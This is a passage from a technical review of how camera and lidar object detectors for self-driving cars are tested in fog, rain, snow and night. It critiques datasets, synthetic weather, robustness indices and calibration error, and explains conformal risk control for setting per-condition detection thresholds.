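Drop size matters as well as the amount of water. In one chamber study that Xia and colleagues describe, lidar returns from a target weakened as the rain increased, then partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The researchers attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and distribution of the drops. Testers should therefore measure the drops and the rainfall along the line of sight, and report both with the results.

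Fog chambers can be too short to reproduce how distant objects look in fog. Mohamed and Huang mention one that is 30 m long. At a visibility of 150 m, 55% of the light from the scene gets through 30 m of fog, compared with 14% through 100 m on the road. To get 14% in the chamber, operators would have to thicken the fog until visibility was 45 m. The contrast would then be right, but a pedestrian at 30 m looks more than three times as tall as one at 100 m and is easier to find.

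### Recordings from the road

The main public datasets differ greatly in size and in how much bad weather they contain.

| Dataset | Bad weather | Size | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | fog, rain, snow, night | 3,134 images in one recent selection | camera |
| DAWN | fog, rain, snow, sand | 1,027 images | camera |
| BDD100K | ordinary mix of weather and light | about 100,000 videos | camera |
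| Seeing Through Fog | fog and other conditions | 1,140 foggy images in one recent selection | camera, lidar, radar |
| S2R-Bench | fog, light and moderate snow | 10,117 labelled frames | camera, lidar, two radars |

The ACDC figure is from *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, which used 1,661 images of rain but fewer than 500 each of fog, snow and night. The fog images contain 2,134 cars but only 23 buses. If an object detector finds 18 of those buses, its recall is 78%, and finding one more would raise it to 83%. DAWN has no official split into training and test images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, so two studies that report results on "the DAWN test set" may have used different images.

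Large datasets can also contain less variety than their size suggests. *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers about 700 km of driving in and around Beijing between December 2023 and January 2024. Its 10,117 frames come from 151 sequences of roughly 20 seconds, an average of 67 frames per sequence. At that rate, the 1,604 frames of fog come from only about 24 sequences, and neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. Testers should therefore keep each sequence whole when they divide such data, and count sequences as well as frames.

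Real foggy images remain scarce compared with those a computer can generate. Mohamed and Huang added synthetic fog to 270,000 clear training images but had 1,140 real foggy images, containing 3,362 labelled objects, to check the result.

### Labelling objects that annotators can barely see

Bad weather affects the annotators who draw the bounding boxes as well as the model. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian in fog, the test will not count a miss when the object detector overlooks the same pedestrian, and it will count a false detection when the detector finds them. The measured miss rate can therefore be too low for bad-weather images.

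One way to label objects that the camera cannot see is to use another sensor. Wang and colleagues drew three-dimensional boxes around objects in the lidar data, up to 100 m away, and projected them into the camera image, so even a car that is invisible to the camera can be labelled. However, snowflakes and fog droplets also disturb lidar, and an object that neither sensor detects stays unlabelled. The projection must also be accurate, because a small error in the angle between the sensors shifts a distant box off its object.

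ACDC's annotators could consult a clear-weather photograph of the same place, and they marked the regions they were still unsure about. Video can also help, because a shape that is unrecognisable at 80 m may be recognisable as a cyclist two seconds later.

Synthetic images have the opposite problem, because they keep labels for objects that are no longer visible. Mohamed and Huang copied all boxes unchanged from the clear images to the synthetic ones, even at a simulated visibility of 50 m. At that visibility, only 0.25% of the light from a car 100 m away reaches the camera, and the 51 brightness steps between the car and the road shrink to a fraction of one step, so no camera model could find the car.

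Testers can reasonably leave such objects out of the miss rate when comparing models, since every model misses them, but they have to include them when judging whether a vehicle can drive safely at a given speed, because the objects are still on the road. They can report the miss rate both ways.

### Clear images of the same places

ACDC pairs its bad-weather images with clear ones from the same locations. Without such pairs, the effect of the weather is hard to separate from that of the place. In the study that supplied the ACDC counts above, the models were trained on clear BDD100K images and tested on ACDC, so the streets and the camera changed along with the weather.

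Suppose a model finds 90% of cars in clear images from its home city and 60% in foggy images from elsewhere. If it finds 80% in clear images from those other locations, 10 of the 30 lost percentage points come from the change of location and 20 from the fog. Developers would need different remedies for each, perhaps adding images from more cities to the training data to address the change of location and adding more foggy images to address the fog.

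Testers can also use the pairs to check synthetic weather directly. They can add fog to the clear image, run a model on it, and compare the output with the model's output on the real foggy image of the same street. This works best for fixed objects, such as signs, lane markings and buildings. Traffic changes between the two visits, so for vehicles and pedestrians testers can only compare averages over many images.

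### How well synthetic results predict real ones

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared how segmentation models trained on Cityscapes performed on filtered images and on images of real bad weather. The team applied the 15 ImageNet-C filters at level 3 to Cityscapes images, used ACDC for the real weather, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across the models. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores lie on a straight line, and 0 would mean they have no linear relation.

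| Filter | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | all of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | night | 0.270 |

Squaring these values gives the share of the differences between models that the filter accounts for, which is 75% for snow but only 12% for fog. The weak result for night is unsurprising, since the brightness filter makes images lighter. The fog result is plausibly weak because the filter ignores distance, but the team hasn't yet tested filters that take depth into account.

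Agnihotri and colleagues go too far in concluding from the high average correlation that researchers need not photograph bad weather. They correlated raw scores rather than losses relative to clear weather, so part of the agreement may only reflect that better models do better on any images. A high correlation also doesn't measure the size of the loss. If three models score 80, 70 and 60 on synthetic images and 50, 40 and 30 on real ones, the correlation is perfect, yet the synthetic test overstates every score by 30 points. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern, with strong agreement for snow and weak agreement for fog and brightness, but it uses the same filters and the same real dataset, so it adds little independent support.

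S2R-Bench shows that tests in simulated weather can greatly underestimate or overestimate how much a model's performance drops. Wang and colleagues trained models on clear-weather data and compared their scores for detecting cars in real and simulated weather. A camera model scored 25.2 in real light snow and between 21.8 and 31.4 in snow simulated by three methods. In real fog it scored only 7.9, compared with 22.7 to 30.6 in simulated fog. A fourth method gave 38.8 for every condition, which suggests that it left the camera images unchanged. A lidar model, in contrast, scored higher in real fog (37.6) than in simulated fog (24.4). The simulated results would therefore lead a developer to expect similar camera and lidar performance in fog, but the lidar model scored almost five times as high in real fog. The real and simulated drives showed different scenes, however, so the weather simulation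 may not explain the whole gap.

The evidence for rain is mixed too. Tijink and colleagues compared four methods of generating synthetic rain with real rain from ACDC. An older method, which draws extreme streaks, lowered segmentation scores far more than real rain did, while two others left them close to the clear-weather level. With their own method, SegFormer's scores largely overlapped with those in real rain, but two other models lost more accuracy, especially at high intensities. The comparison pools all ten synthetic intensities and doesn't match them to measured rainfall, so some overlap would be likely even if individual levels were wrong.

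Synthetic tests can also favour the wrong model. Mohamed and Huang trained some object detectors on clear images and others on synthetic fog. The fog-trained models did better in synthetic fog, but on real foggy images the clear-trained model scored slightly higher, with a mean average precision of 0.065 against 0.063 and 0.059 for the two fog-trained models. These differences were larger than the variation between training runs, but all the scores were very low, partly because the real images came from another region. The reversal is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not prove that training on synthetic fog does harm.

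How realistic synthetic weather looks is a poor guide to how useful it is for testing. In Mohamed and Huang's study, 22 people preferred the new synthetic fog to an older version in 93% of 440 comparisons, but the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy when they used each kind to prepare models for real fog. In the study by Agnihotri and colleagues, the snow filter had the highest correlation, although its images look very different from real snow. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) used AI models as judges. They rated the snow as realistic in 91.7% of their verdicts on real snow images and 92.5% of those on snow from two image-editing models.

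For now, synthetic images are most useful for finding weak points and for testing many severity levels around a limit. Before using them to choose a model or approve a release, testers should run several models on both synthetic and real images of the same condition and compare the losses as well as the rankings. Real recordings matter most for fog and night, where the evidence is weakest.

### Waymo's account of its own tests

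Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, combines several of these sources. According to its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the company validates its system on real roads, on closed courses and in large-scale simulation. In October 2025 it said its vehicles already handled rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and it was extending the same approach to snow.

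Waymo reported driving tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra. It tests extreme situations, such as losing grip on ice, on closed courses. It continues testing in simulation after the snow has melted and also simulates rare events. Waymo's example is the snowfall in New Orleans in early 2025. Its vehicles carry cameras, radar and lidar, with heating and automatic cleaning to keep the sensors clear.

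This description comes from Waymo itself and includes no miss rates, pass limits or visibility levels. Waymo also doesn't say how closely its simulated snow agrees with its road tests, so outsiders can't tell how far to trust the simulated miles.

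## Measuring how much performance is lost

A weather test produces a score for each condition. Testers judge a model's robustness by comparing these scores with its score in clear weather, and they often combine the comparisons into a single number. Both steps can mislead, and one 2026 study reports its results in enough detail to show where.

### Five object detectors trained only on clear weather

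In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They then measured accuracy on another 3,563 clear images from BDD100K and, without further training, on ACDC's images of fog, rain, snow and night. Three of the detectors are YOLO models (the small YOLOv8n and the medium-sized YOLOv8m and YOLO11m), and the other two are Faster R-CNN and DETR. DETR uses a transformer, a type of neural network that relates all parts of an image to one another.

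The test covered cars, buses, trucks and people, and each class counts for a quarter of the mAP50, however few objects it has. The team summarised the losses with two formulas:

Drop (%) = max(0, (clear mAP50 − weather mAP50) / clear mAP50 × 100)

Weather Robustness Index = average mAP50 over the four ACDC conditions / clear mAP50

An index of 0.75 means that a model keeps three-quarters of its clear-weather score on average.

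| Model | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Average of the four | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0.688 | 0.517 | 0.516 | 0.317 | 0.509 | 0.75 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.505 | 0.514 | 0.316 | 0.501 | 0.75 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0.608 | 0.425 | 0.461 | 0.256 | 0.437 | 0.73 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.600 | 0.452 | 0.470 | 0.278 | 0.450 | 0.80 |
| DETR | 0.280 | 0.271 | 0.181 | 0.211 | 0.104 | 0.192 | 0.69 |

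YOLO11m lost 24% of its score in rain, 24% in snow and 54% at night, but scored slightly higher in fog than in clear weather. All five models did worst at night, with losses between 50% and 63%.

### How the index can favour a worse model

Faster R-CNN has the highest index, but YOLO11m scored higher in fog, rain, snow and at night. YOLO11m was ahead in 14 of the 16 combinations of class and condition. The exceptions were buses in snow and trucks at night, with only 68 and 22 objects. Faster R-CNN ranks first because the formula divides by the clear-weather score, which is much lower for that model. A developer who chose by the index would get a model that performs worse in all four conditions.

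An older benchmark uses nearly the same ratio but avoids this problem. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) reports the share of its clean-image score that a model keeps on distorted images, but ranks models by their score on the distorted images. One of its results illustrates why. A model trained on images repainted in the style of random paintings, so that it would rely less on texture, kept 89.5% of its clear-weather score in real snow, compared with 84.9% for the ordinary model. But its score in snow was only 18.7 out of 100, compared with 23.6 for the ordinary model.

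DETR's last place is poor evidence about transformers. Its clear-weather score of 0.280 is less than half of YOLO11m's, so it was doing badly even without bad weather. Mahin and colleagues trained all five models with the same learning rate and 100 passes through the training data, but settings that suit one design can leave another badly trained. The ranking also depends on measuring each model's loss relative to its clear-weather score. In absolute terms, DETR lost 0.088 and YOLO11m lost 0.172. DETR's loss was the smallest of the five, so by that measure it would rank first.

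The index also depends heavily on which conditions it includes. Night makes up a quarter of the average here, although it is a lighting condition rather than a weather condition. Leaving it out raises YOLO11m's index from 0.75 to 0.84 and Faster R-CNN's from 0.80 to 0.91. On the researchers' scale, YOLO11m then moves from "moderately weak" to "moderately robust", and Faster R-CNN moves to "highly robust".

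### Gains that the Drop formula hides

The Drop formula replaces every gain with zero. Faster R-CNN's score rose by 7% in fog, and the table of Drops lists this as 0.00. The index counts the same gain in full. If the fog score had equalled the clear one, Faster R-CNN's index would be 0.79 instead of 0.80, just low enough for the label "moderately weak".

Counting gains as zero also makes the average loss too large when the measurements are noisy. Suppose light drizzle has no effect on a model, and five training runs show changes of −4%, −2%, 0, +2% and +4%. These changes average zero, but the average Drop is 1.2% when the gains are counted as zero.

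An implausible gain suggests that something besides the weather has changed. All five models scored between 8% and 25% higher on buses in fog than on buses in clear weather. Fog doesn't make a bus easier to see, but the 23 buses in the foggy images may have been close to the camera or easy to detect for other reasons. Without the bus class, YOLO11m's score falls from 0.701 in clear weather to 0.686 in fog, so its apparent gain becomes a loss of 2%.

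### What changed besides the weather

BDD100K comes from American roads, while the makers of *ACDC* (2021) recorded their images in Switzerland with a GoPro camera.

Results from a single dataset give a rough idea of how much the change of place and camera could matter. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather BDD100K images and tested it on other BDD100K images.

| Share of the clear or daytime score that Faster R-CNN kept | Rain | Snow | Night |
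|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K to BDD100K (Michaelis and colleagues) | 99% | 85% | 72% |
| BDD100K to ACDC (Mahin and colleagues) | 81% | 84% | 50% |

The results for snow agree closely, but rain barely reduced accuracy within BDD100K and reduced it considerably in the move to ACDC. The new place and camera may have caused much of that loss. BDD100K's rain may also be milder, since Michaelis and colleagues note that images labeled "rainy" often show only a wet road. They also used a stricter accuracy measure, which averages over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The comparison can't show how much of the 19% loss in rain came from the rain itself.

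The number of rainy images is also puzzling. ACDC's 4,006 bad-weather images are split equally among four conditions, so about 1,000 show rain, and only about 500 of those have public labels. Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rainy images. If the extra images include some without rain, their rain score doesn't measure performance in rain alone.

The result showing almost no loss in fog is the one most likely to mislead a developer. Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds different levels of synthetic fog to the same street scenes. The model kept 83% of its score at a visibility of about 600 m, 69% at 300 m and 51% at 150 m. The last figure may be too low, because the synthetic images keep the labels of objects that nobody could see. But *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) also reports a strong effect in daytime recordings, where YOLOv5's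 scores for vehicles in fog came close to those in dry weather only at short distances.

Differences in the objects pictured could explain why fog appears not to reduce performance on ACDC. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) reports that object detection scored lower on ACDC's clear images than on some of its bad-weather images. The clear images contained more small and difficult objects, and the objects in the bad-weather images were larger on average.

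An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 80% of the objects in the clear images are small, and that the model misses 40% of the small objects and 5% of the large ones. Its overall miss rate is 32 + 1 = 33%. In fog it does worse on both sizes, missing 60% of small objects and 10% of large ones, but only 30% of the objects in the foggy images are small. The overall miss rate is therefore 18 + 7 = 25%, and the model appears to perform better in fog. If the foggy images had the same mix of sizes as the clear ones, it would miss 48 + 2 = 50%.

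### Twenty-two trucks and one training run

The night images contain 2,000 cars, 829 people, 57 buses and 22 trucks. Because each class counts equally, the 79 buses and trucks determine half of the night score, though they make up less than 3% of the objects. YOLO11m's scores at night fell by 91% for trucks and 78% for buses, but only 22% for cars and 35% for people. If only cars and people counted, its overall loss at night would be 27%, about half of the 54% in the study.

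The three YOLO models each found 5 of the 22 trucks, a recall of 0.23. A confidence interval gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with such a result. For a share p measured on n objects, the Wilson interval is

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ),

where z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 5/22 and n = 22, it runs from 0.10 to 0.43. The true recall could be one truck in ten or more than four in ten, and a developer would treat those two models very differently.

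Even this range assumes that the 22 trucks are independent. If several are the same truck in consecutive images, or stand in the same dark street, the images contain less information and the true interval is wider.

The apparent differences between models are similarly uncertain. Faster R-CNN found 9 of the trucks and YOLO11m found 5. The evidence for Faster R-CNN is strongest if it found the same five trucks as YOLO11m and four others. Even then, if each of those four had been equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the same one an eighth of the time. Faster R-CNN also produced more false detections, and only 7% of its truck boxes were correct, compared with 13% for YOLO11m. Its higher recall may therefore come partly from drawing more boxes.

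The study also reports only one training run per model, with a fixed random seed of 42. The seed determines things such as the model's starting values and the order of the training images. Fixing it lets other researchers repeat the run, but a single run doesn't show how much the results would vary with another seed. The indices of YOLOv8m and YOLO11m, 0.7479 and 0.7473, are too close to rank on this evidence.

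### Why calibration error can stay low when accuracy falls

Mahin and colleagues found that YOLO11m was slightly better calibrated at night than in clear weather, with an expected calibration error of 0.014 compared with 0.021, even though its mAP50 fell by more than half.

To compute the expected calibration error, testers sort a model's boxes into bins by score, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. In each bin they take the gap between the average score and the precision, and then average the gaps, weighted by the number of boxes:

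ECE = Σ (boxes in bin / all boxes) × | precision in bin − average score in bin |.

In ordinary classification, the formula uses accuracy instead of precision. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) explains that accuracy doesn't work for object detectors because nobody can count all the background patches that a model correctly left without a box. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) introduced a version of the formula that also accounts for properties of each box, such as its position.

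None of these formulas includes objects that the model missed, because a missed object has no box and so no score. Suppose a street contains 100 cars. In clear weather a model draws 80 boxes, all with a score of 0.9, and 72 are correct. In fog it draws only 30 boxes, again all with a score of 0.9, and 27 are correct. Precision is 90% both times, which matches the score, so the calibration error stays at zero even though the number of missed cars rises from 28 to 73.

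Many low-scoring boxes can lower the error further. If 100 boxes have a score of 0.8 and only 50 are correct, the error is 0.30. Adding 1,900 boxes with a score of 0.01, of which 19 are correct, lowers the error to 0.015, although the 0.8 scores, which would make a car brake, are as wrong as before. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) notes that object detectors' scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, so this could realistically happen. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) describes the measure as less informative for safety because the fullest bins dominate it.

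Comparing errors between model families is risky. In the 2026 study, the errors were below 0.03 for YOLO models, at least 0.20 for Faster R-CNN and at least 0.43 for DETR, but some of that gap may reflect how many low-scoring boxes each model produces. A comparison needs to use the same minimum score for all models and report results for each bin as well as the average.

Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, observed the same failure in an experiment. They added increasing amounts of noise and blur to the test images of a YOLOv5 model, in five steps. The usual calibration error rose slightly at first and then fell as the images got worse. They proposed three alternatives that include missed objects, all of which rose steadily. The simplest is

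Σ over correct boxes (1 − score)² + Σ over false detections (score)² + number of missed objects.

For the invented street, this gives 35.2 in clear weather and 75.7 in fog. Misses contribute 28 and 73 of these points, so the result is close to a plain count of missed cars. A safety report would probably be clearer if it gave the miss rate and the calibration error side by side.

Recalibration can't recover the lost performance either. When Conde and colleagues replaced each score with the precision measured for its bin, the usual calibration error improved on undistorted images, but the three new measures did not. The method only adjusts the scores of existing boxes, so it can't add a box for an object the model missed.

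### Combining the conditions

A plain average weights all conditions equally, the worst case uses only the condition with the poorest result, and an exposure-weighted average weights each condition by how often the vehicle encounters it. These measures can favour different models. The example below uses invented numbers for the miss rate at a fixed operating threshold. This metric is closer to what happens on the road than mAP50, although *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes that weather studies usually report mAP.

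| | Clear | Rain | Snow | Fog | Plain average | Worst case | Weighted by exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of objects encountered | 80% | 15% | 4% | 1% | | | |
| Model A | 4% | 8% | 12% | 40% | 16% | 40% | **5.3%** |
| Model B | 8% | 10% | 12% | 18% | 12% | **18%** | 8.6% |
| Model C | 5% | 6% | 7% | 26% | **11%** | 26% | 5.4% |

Each model ranks first under one of the three methods. The weighted average gives the share of all objects that the system will miss. Its weights must therefore be shares of objects rather than of time, since an hour of fog on an empty road contains fewer pedestrians than an hour of sunshine in town.

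Weighted averages also hide high miss rates in rare conditions. Model A misses 40% of objects in fog, but this adds only 0.4 percentage points to its weighted miss rate. The weighted rates also apply only to one place and period. If the fleet moves to a foggy coast, where 10% of objects appear in fog and 71% in clear weather, the rates become 8.5% for A, 9.5% for B and 7.3% for C, so C replaces A as the best model.

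The worst case is useful for safety because good results elsewhere can't hide a failure, but it is sensitive to chance. Suppose testers divide their data into 20 combinations of weather and class, with 50 objects in each, and the true miss rate is 10% for every combination. The worst combination will typically show a miss rate of about 18%, and dividing the same data more finely would tend to push that figure higher.

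A plain average is the hardest to justify, because its weights depend only on how the testers divided the conditions. If they split rain into light and heavy, rain counts twice. Testers can still use a plain average to compare models on a fixed benchmark, but a release decision needs a pass limit for each condition and a weighted average to estimate the total number of misses.

### A better test with the same datasets

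A fairer version of the 2026 study could use ACDC's 1,503 labeled clear images of the same places. Running each model on clear BDD100K images, clear ACDC images and bad-weather ACDC images would largely separate the effect of the weather from that of the new place and camera.

Paired images can still differ in more than the weather. The ACDC team put the camera behind the windscreen only in fog, rain and snow, so those images were taken through glass and the clear ones were not. Traffic also differs between visits. To allow for this, testers can calculate each set's miss rates separately for small, medium and large objects, then average them using the proportions of each size in the clear images.

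Light should be a separate factor from weather. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, for instance, reports YOLOv5's scores for each kind of weather separately for day and night. Testers can then see whether rain at night lowers the scores more than the separate losses from rain and darkness would suggest.

Each model also needs its own settings, chosen using clear validation images, and several training runs. If five runs with different seeds gave an index of 0.73, 0.74, 0.75, 0.76 and 0.77, the mean would be 0.75, with a 95% interval of about 0.73 to 0.77. Those runs would be enough to distinguish the model from one at 0.65, but not from one at 0.76.

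Repeating the training with different seeds shows how much the result varies between runs, but not how much it depends on the particular streets in the test set. To estimate that, testers can use the bootstrap to calculate an interval, resampling whole scenes. From a test set of 40 scenes, a program draws 40 at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some scenes can occur more than once and others not at all. It calculates the performance loss from all the objects in the drawn scenes, then repeats the draw and the calculation perhaps 2,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. The clear and bad-weather images of a place must stay together in every draw, and testers comparing two models should use the same draws for both.

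Drawing scenes instead of single objects can make a large difference. Suppose the 40 scenes contain 20 pedestrians each, 800 in total, and the model misses 20% of them. If the pedestrians were independent, the 95% interval would be about 20% ± 3 percentage points. But people in the same scene share the same light, rain and distance from the camera, so the model tends to find or miss them together. If the correlation between their outcomes is ρ and each scene has m objects, the effective number of objects is

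n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With ρ = 0.3, the 800 pedestrians provide as much information as about 119 independent ones, and the interval widens to about ± 7 points. To narrow it to ± 5 points, the testers would need about 83 scenes. Adding more frames from the 40 scenes they already have would barely narrow it.

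## Setting the decision threshold for each weather condition

A driving system uses one operating threshold, but mAP50 summarizes performance across all thresholds, so mAP50 doesn't show how many objects the car will miss. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) pointed out that it doesn't help developers choose a threshold either.

Two models with similar mAP50 can have very different miss rates at the same threshold. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) compared two small object detectors with mAP50 values of 0.746 and 0.771. At a threshold of 0.5, the first missed 17.3% of the images that contained fire or smoke, and the second missed 8.4%. To miss only 5%, the first needed a threshold of about 0.28 and the second about 0.42.

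The best threshold for a single model also changes with the images. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) ran a fixed YOLOv10 model on clean and artificially degraded photographs of people. The threshold that gave the highest F1, a score that combines precision and recall equally, fell from about 0.27 on clean images to about 0.05 on heavily pixelated ones.

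### Misses and false detections at one threshold

The miss rate and the average number of false detections per image describe a system's performance at its operating threshold. A false detection is a box above the threshold that matches no object.

Suppose a test set has 200 images with 1,000 objects. At a threshold of 0.5, a model finds 700 of them and makes 60 false detections, so it misses 30% of the objects and averages 0.3 false detections per image. At 0.2, it finds 820 and makes 500 false detections, so it misses 18% and averages 2.5 per image. Testers need both the miss rate and the false detections per image, because a threshold of zero always gives the lowest miss rate but usually too many false detections for the model to be useful.

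They also have to state how they average the misses. If the model misses a pedestrian who is the only object in one image and finds all 19 cars in another, it has missed 5% of the objects, but its average miss rate per image is 50%. The method below averages over images, so a lone pedestrian on an empty road counts for more than one car in a traffic jam.

### Conformal risk control, step by step

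Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate within a budget. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for any model whose output has an adjustable setting. Applied to an object detector, it starts with n labelled images that played no part in training, called the calibration set. For every candidate threshold, testers calculate each image's loss, which is the share of its objects that the model misses, and average the losses over the n images. They then choose the highest threshold at which

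n/(n+1) × mean calibration loss + 1/(n+1) ≤ budget.

With 100 images and a budget of 20%, the mean calibration loss may be at most 19.2%. The invented results below show the effect of the correction.

| Threshold | Mean calibration loss | Left side of the formula | Within 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 31.0% | 31.7% | no |
| 0.25 | 19.5% | 20.3% | no |
| 0.24 | 19.0% | 19.8% | yes |
| 0.10 | 14.0% | 14.9% | yes |

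The testers would choose 0.24. A threshold of 0.10 also meets the budget but would let through more false detections for no required benefit.

The extra 1/(n+1) accounts for the next image, which the testers haven't seen. Suppose they could see all 101 images and chose the highest threshold at which the average loss was at most 20%. If the next image is equally likely to be any of the 101, its expected loss at that threshold is at most 20%. Because the testers can't see the next image, they assume the model will miss everything in it. Their threshold is therefore never higher than the one they would choose after seeing all 101 images. Lowering a threshold cannot increase the number of misses, so the expected loss is still at most 20%.

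The correction matters most for small calibration sets. With 20 images and a budget of 20%, the mean loss on those images may be at most 16%. A budget of 1% requires at least 99 images, and with exactly 99 the model must miss nothing in any of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove a limit on how cautious the method can be. Under slightly stronger assumptions, the expected loss is at least the budget minus 2/(n+1), or about 18% for 100 images and a budget of 20%.

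The proof doesn't work for a loss that can rise as the threshold falls. Lowering the threshold adds both correct and false boxes, so precision can rise or fall, and testers can't put precision or F1 directly into the formula. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) derives guarantees for such losses, but these guarantees require a calibration set that is large relative to the number of candidate thresholds.

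### Objects that no threshold can recover

Lowering the threshold helps only if the model has drawn a box around the object. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark that changes the context in which objects appear, found that in most of the additional misses, no box at any score overlapped the object enough.

Objects that never get a box set a minimum miss rate. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) assume that the loss falls to zero at the lowest threshold, which is false if there are such objects. The theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues requires only that each image's loss be within the budget at the lowest threshold, but an image whose only pedestrian gets no box breaks that condition too. Their proof still works if the average loss over all n + 1 images is within the budget at that threshold. If the minimum miss rate is close to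 the budget, a few images with such objects can, by chance, push the average over the budget. Testers should then report that no threshold meets it.

### What separate thresholds cost

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a November 2026 study, applied this method separately to each weather condition. The team used YOLOv8x, a large object detector trained on ordinary photographs, and left it unchanged. They repeatedly split the images at random into calibration and test halves, and set a miss budget of 20%.

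| Images | Threshold | Objects missed | False detections per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | one for all weather | 25.1% | not given |
| DAWN, each condition | one per condition | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | from clear days | 28% to 36% | not given |
| BDD100K, night | one per condition | within the 20% budget | 43 to 117 |

The single threshold for DAWN exceeded the miss budget in fog in 98% of 200 random splits. It was set on all weather conditions together, so easier conditions could offset the misses in fog. Separate thresholds fixed this but produced more false detections, which a vehicle might tolerate, particularly if later software discards boxes that appear in only one frame.

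The false detections are much harder to accept at night. Becker and colleagues' label counts for BDD100K work out to about 11 vehicles and people per image of a city street at night. Reducing the miss rate from 28–36% to 20% therefore finds roughly one or two more objects per image, but the car has to deal with dozens of false detections, or more than a hundred.

One likely reason is the floor on the miss rate, since 11% to 18% of objects in the study never got a matching box, even at a score of 0.001. If 18 of every 100 objects have no box, a budget of 20 misses allows only 2 among the other 82. The threshold must then be low enough to admit almost every faint candidate, along with a lot of background.

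In medicine, too, the same budget can lead to very different numbers of false detections. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) applied the method to a model that detects small growths in lung scans. According to the summary in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, with a 10% budget the model made 2.25 false detections per scan for growths that at least three readers had marked, but 118 on a set with less agreement among readers.

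### Putting a price on a miss

A miss budget leaves the number of false detections to chance. The same team therefore proposed a rule in which users choose a price λ, the number of false detections they would accept to avoid one miss. The total cost is

λ × misses + false detections.

Suppose a box has a probability p of containing a real object. Keeping it costs 1 − p false detections on average, and dropping it costs λ × p. Keeping it is cheaper, or equally cheap, when

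p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ).

At λ = 1, the system keeps boxes that are at least 50% likely to be real. At λ = 9 the threshold is 10%, and at λ = 99 it is 1%.

Users can apply the penalty through a single score threshold or judge each box separately. To judge boxes separately, the team trained a model made up of many small decision trees on 21,831 BDD100K images. The model estimates p from 68 features, including the box's score, size, position and overlap with higher-scoring boxes, and doesn't need the weather as an input.

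Choosing a threshold by F1 or F2 implies a value of λ, which is how many times worse a missed pedestrian is than a false detection. When each box is judged separately, the threshold with the highest F1 on these data corresponds to λ ≈ 1.8, so a missed pedestrian counts as less than twice as bad as a false detection. The threshold with the highest F2, which gives recall more weight, corresponds to about 6.2. Developers of a braking system would probably want a much higher λ than either.

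When misses and false alarms had fixed weights, separate weather thresholds brought almost no benefit, with a total weighted error 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single threshold. This is compatible with the earlier results because the two methods have different aims. When darkness hides more objects, the threshold must fall to keep misses within a fixed limit. With fixed weights, it changes only if boxes near the threshold become more or less likely to be real. Becker and colleagues found something similar for vehicles in BDD100K, where separate weather thresholds raised F1 by at most 0.014 overall and slightly lowered it in daytime rain and snow. They had only 143 foggy images, too few to judge fog.

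Fog may well be an exception. Among DAWN's foggy images, 17% of the boxes with an estimated probability near 9.1% were real. The estimate was too low, so at λ = 10 the rule would discard some boxes worth keeping. This is the opposite of the invented example in the first section, where a box with a given score was less likely to be real in fog.

### Which results exist so far

The results for separate weather thresholds come from completed experiments, but most of the evaluation of the pricing rule is still only planned. The team reports that adding the object detector's internal outputs to the features reduced the cost by 2.8% on BDD100K and 0.5% on DAWN, compared with a simpler version of the same rule. It hasn't yet reported whether judging each box separately beats a single threshold at the same price, the main comparison it planned.

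The estimated probabilities have a reported calibration error of only 0.11 percentage points on BDD100K. This is weak support for the estimates, because each training image contains about 150 candidate boxes, and many obvious background boxes can keep the error low. The share of real boxes near each limit, which the team also intends to report, is more informative.

DAWN is also not an entirely fresh test set. The researchers list the DAWN result among their reasons for choosing the features, although they write that they did not use DAWN to make any choices.

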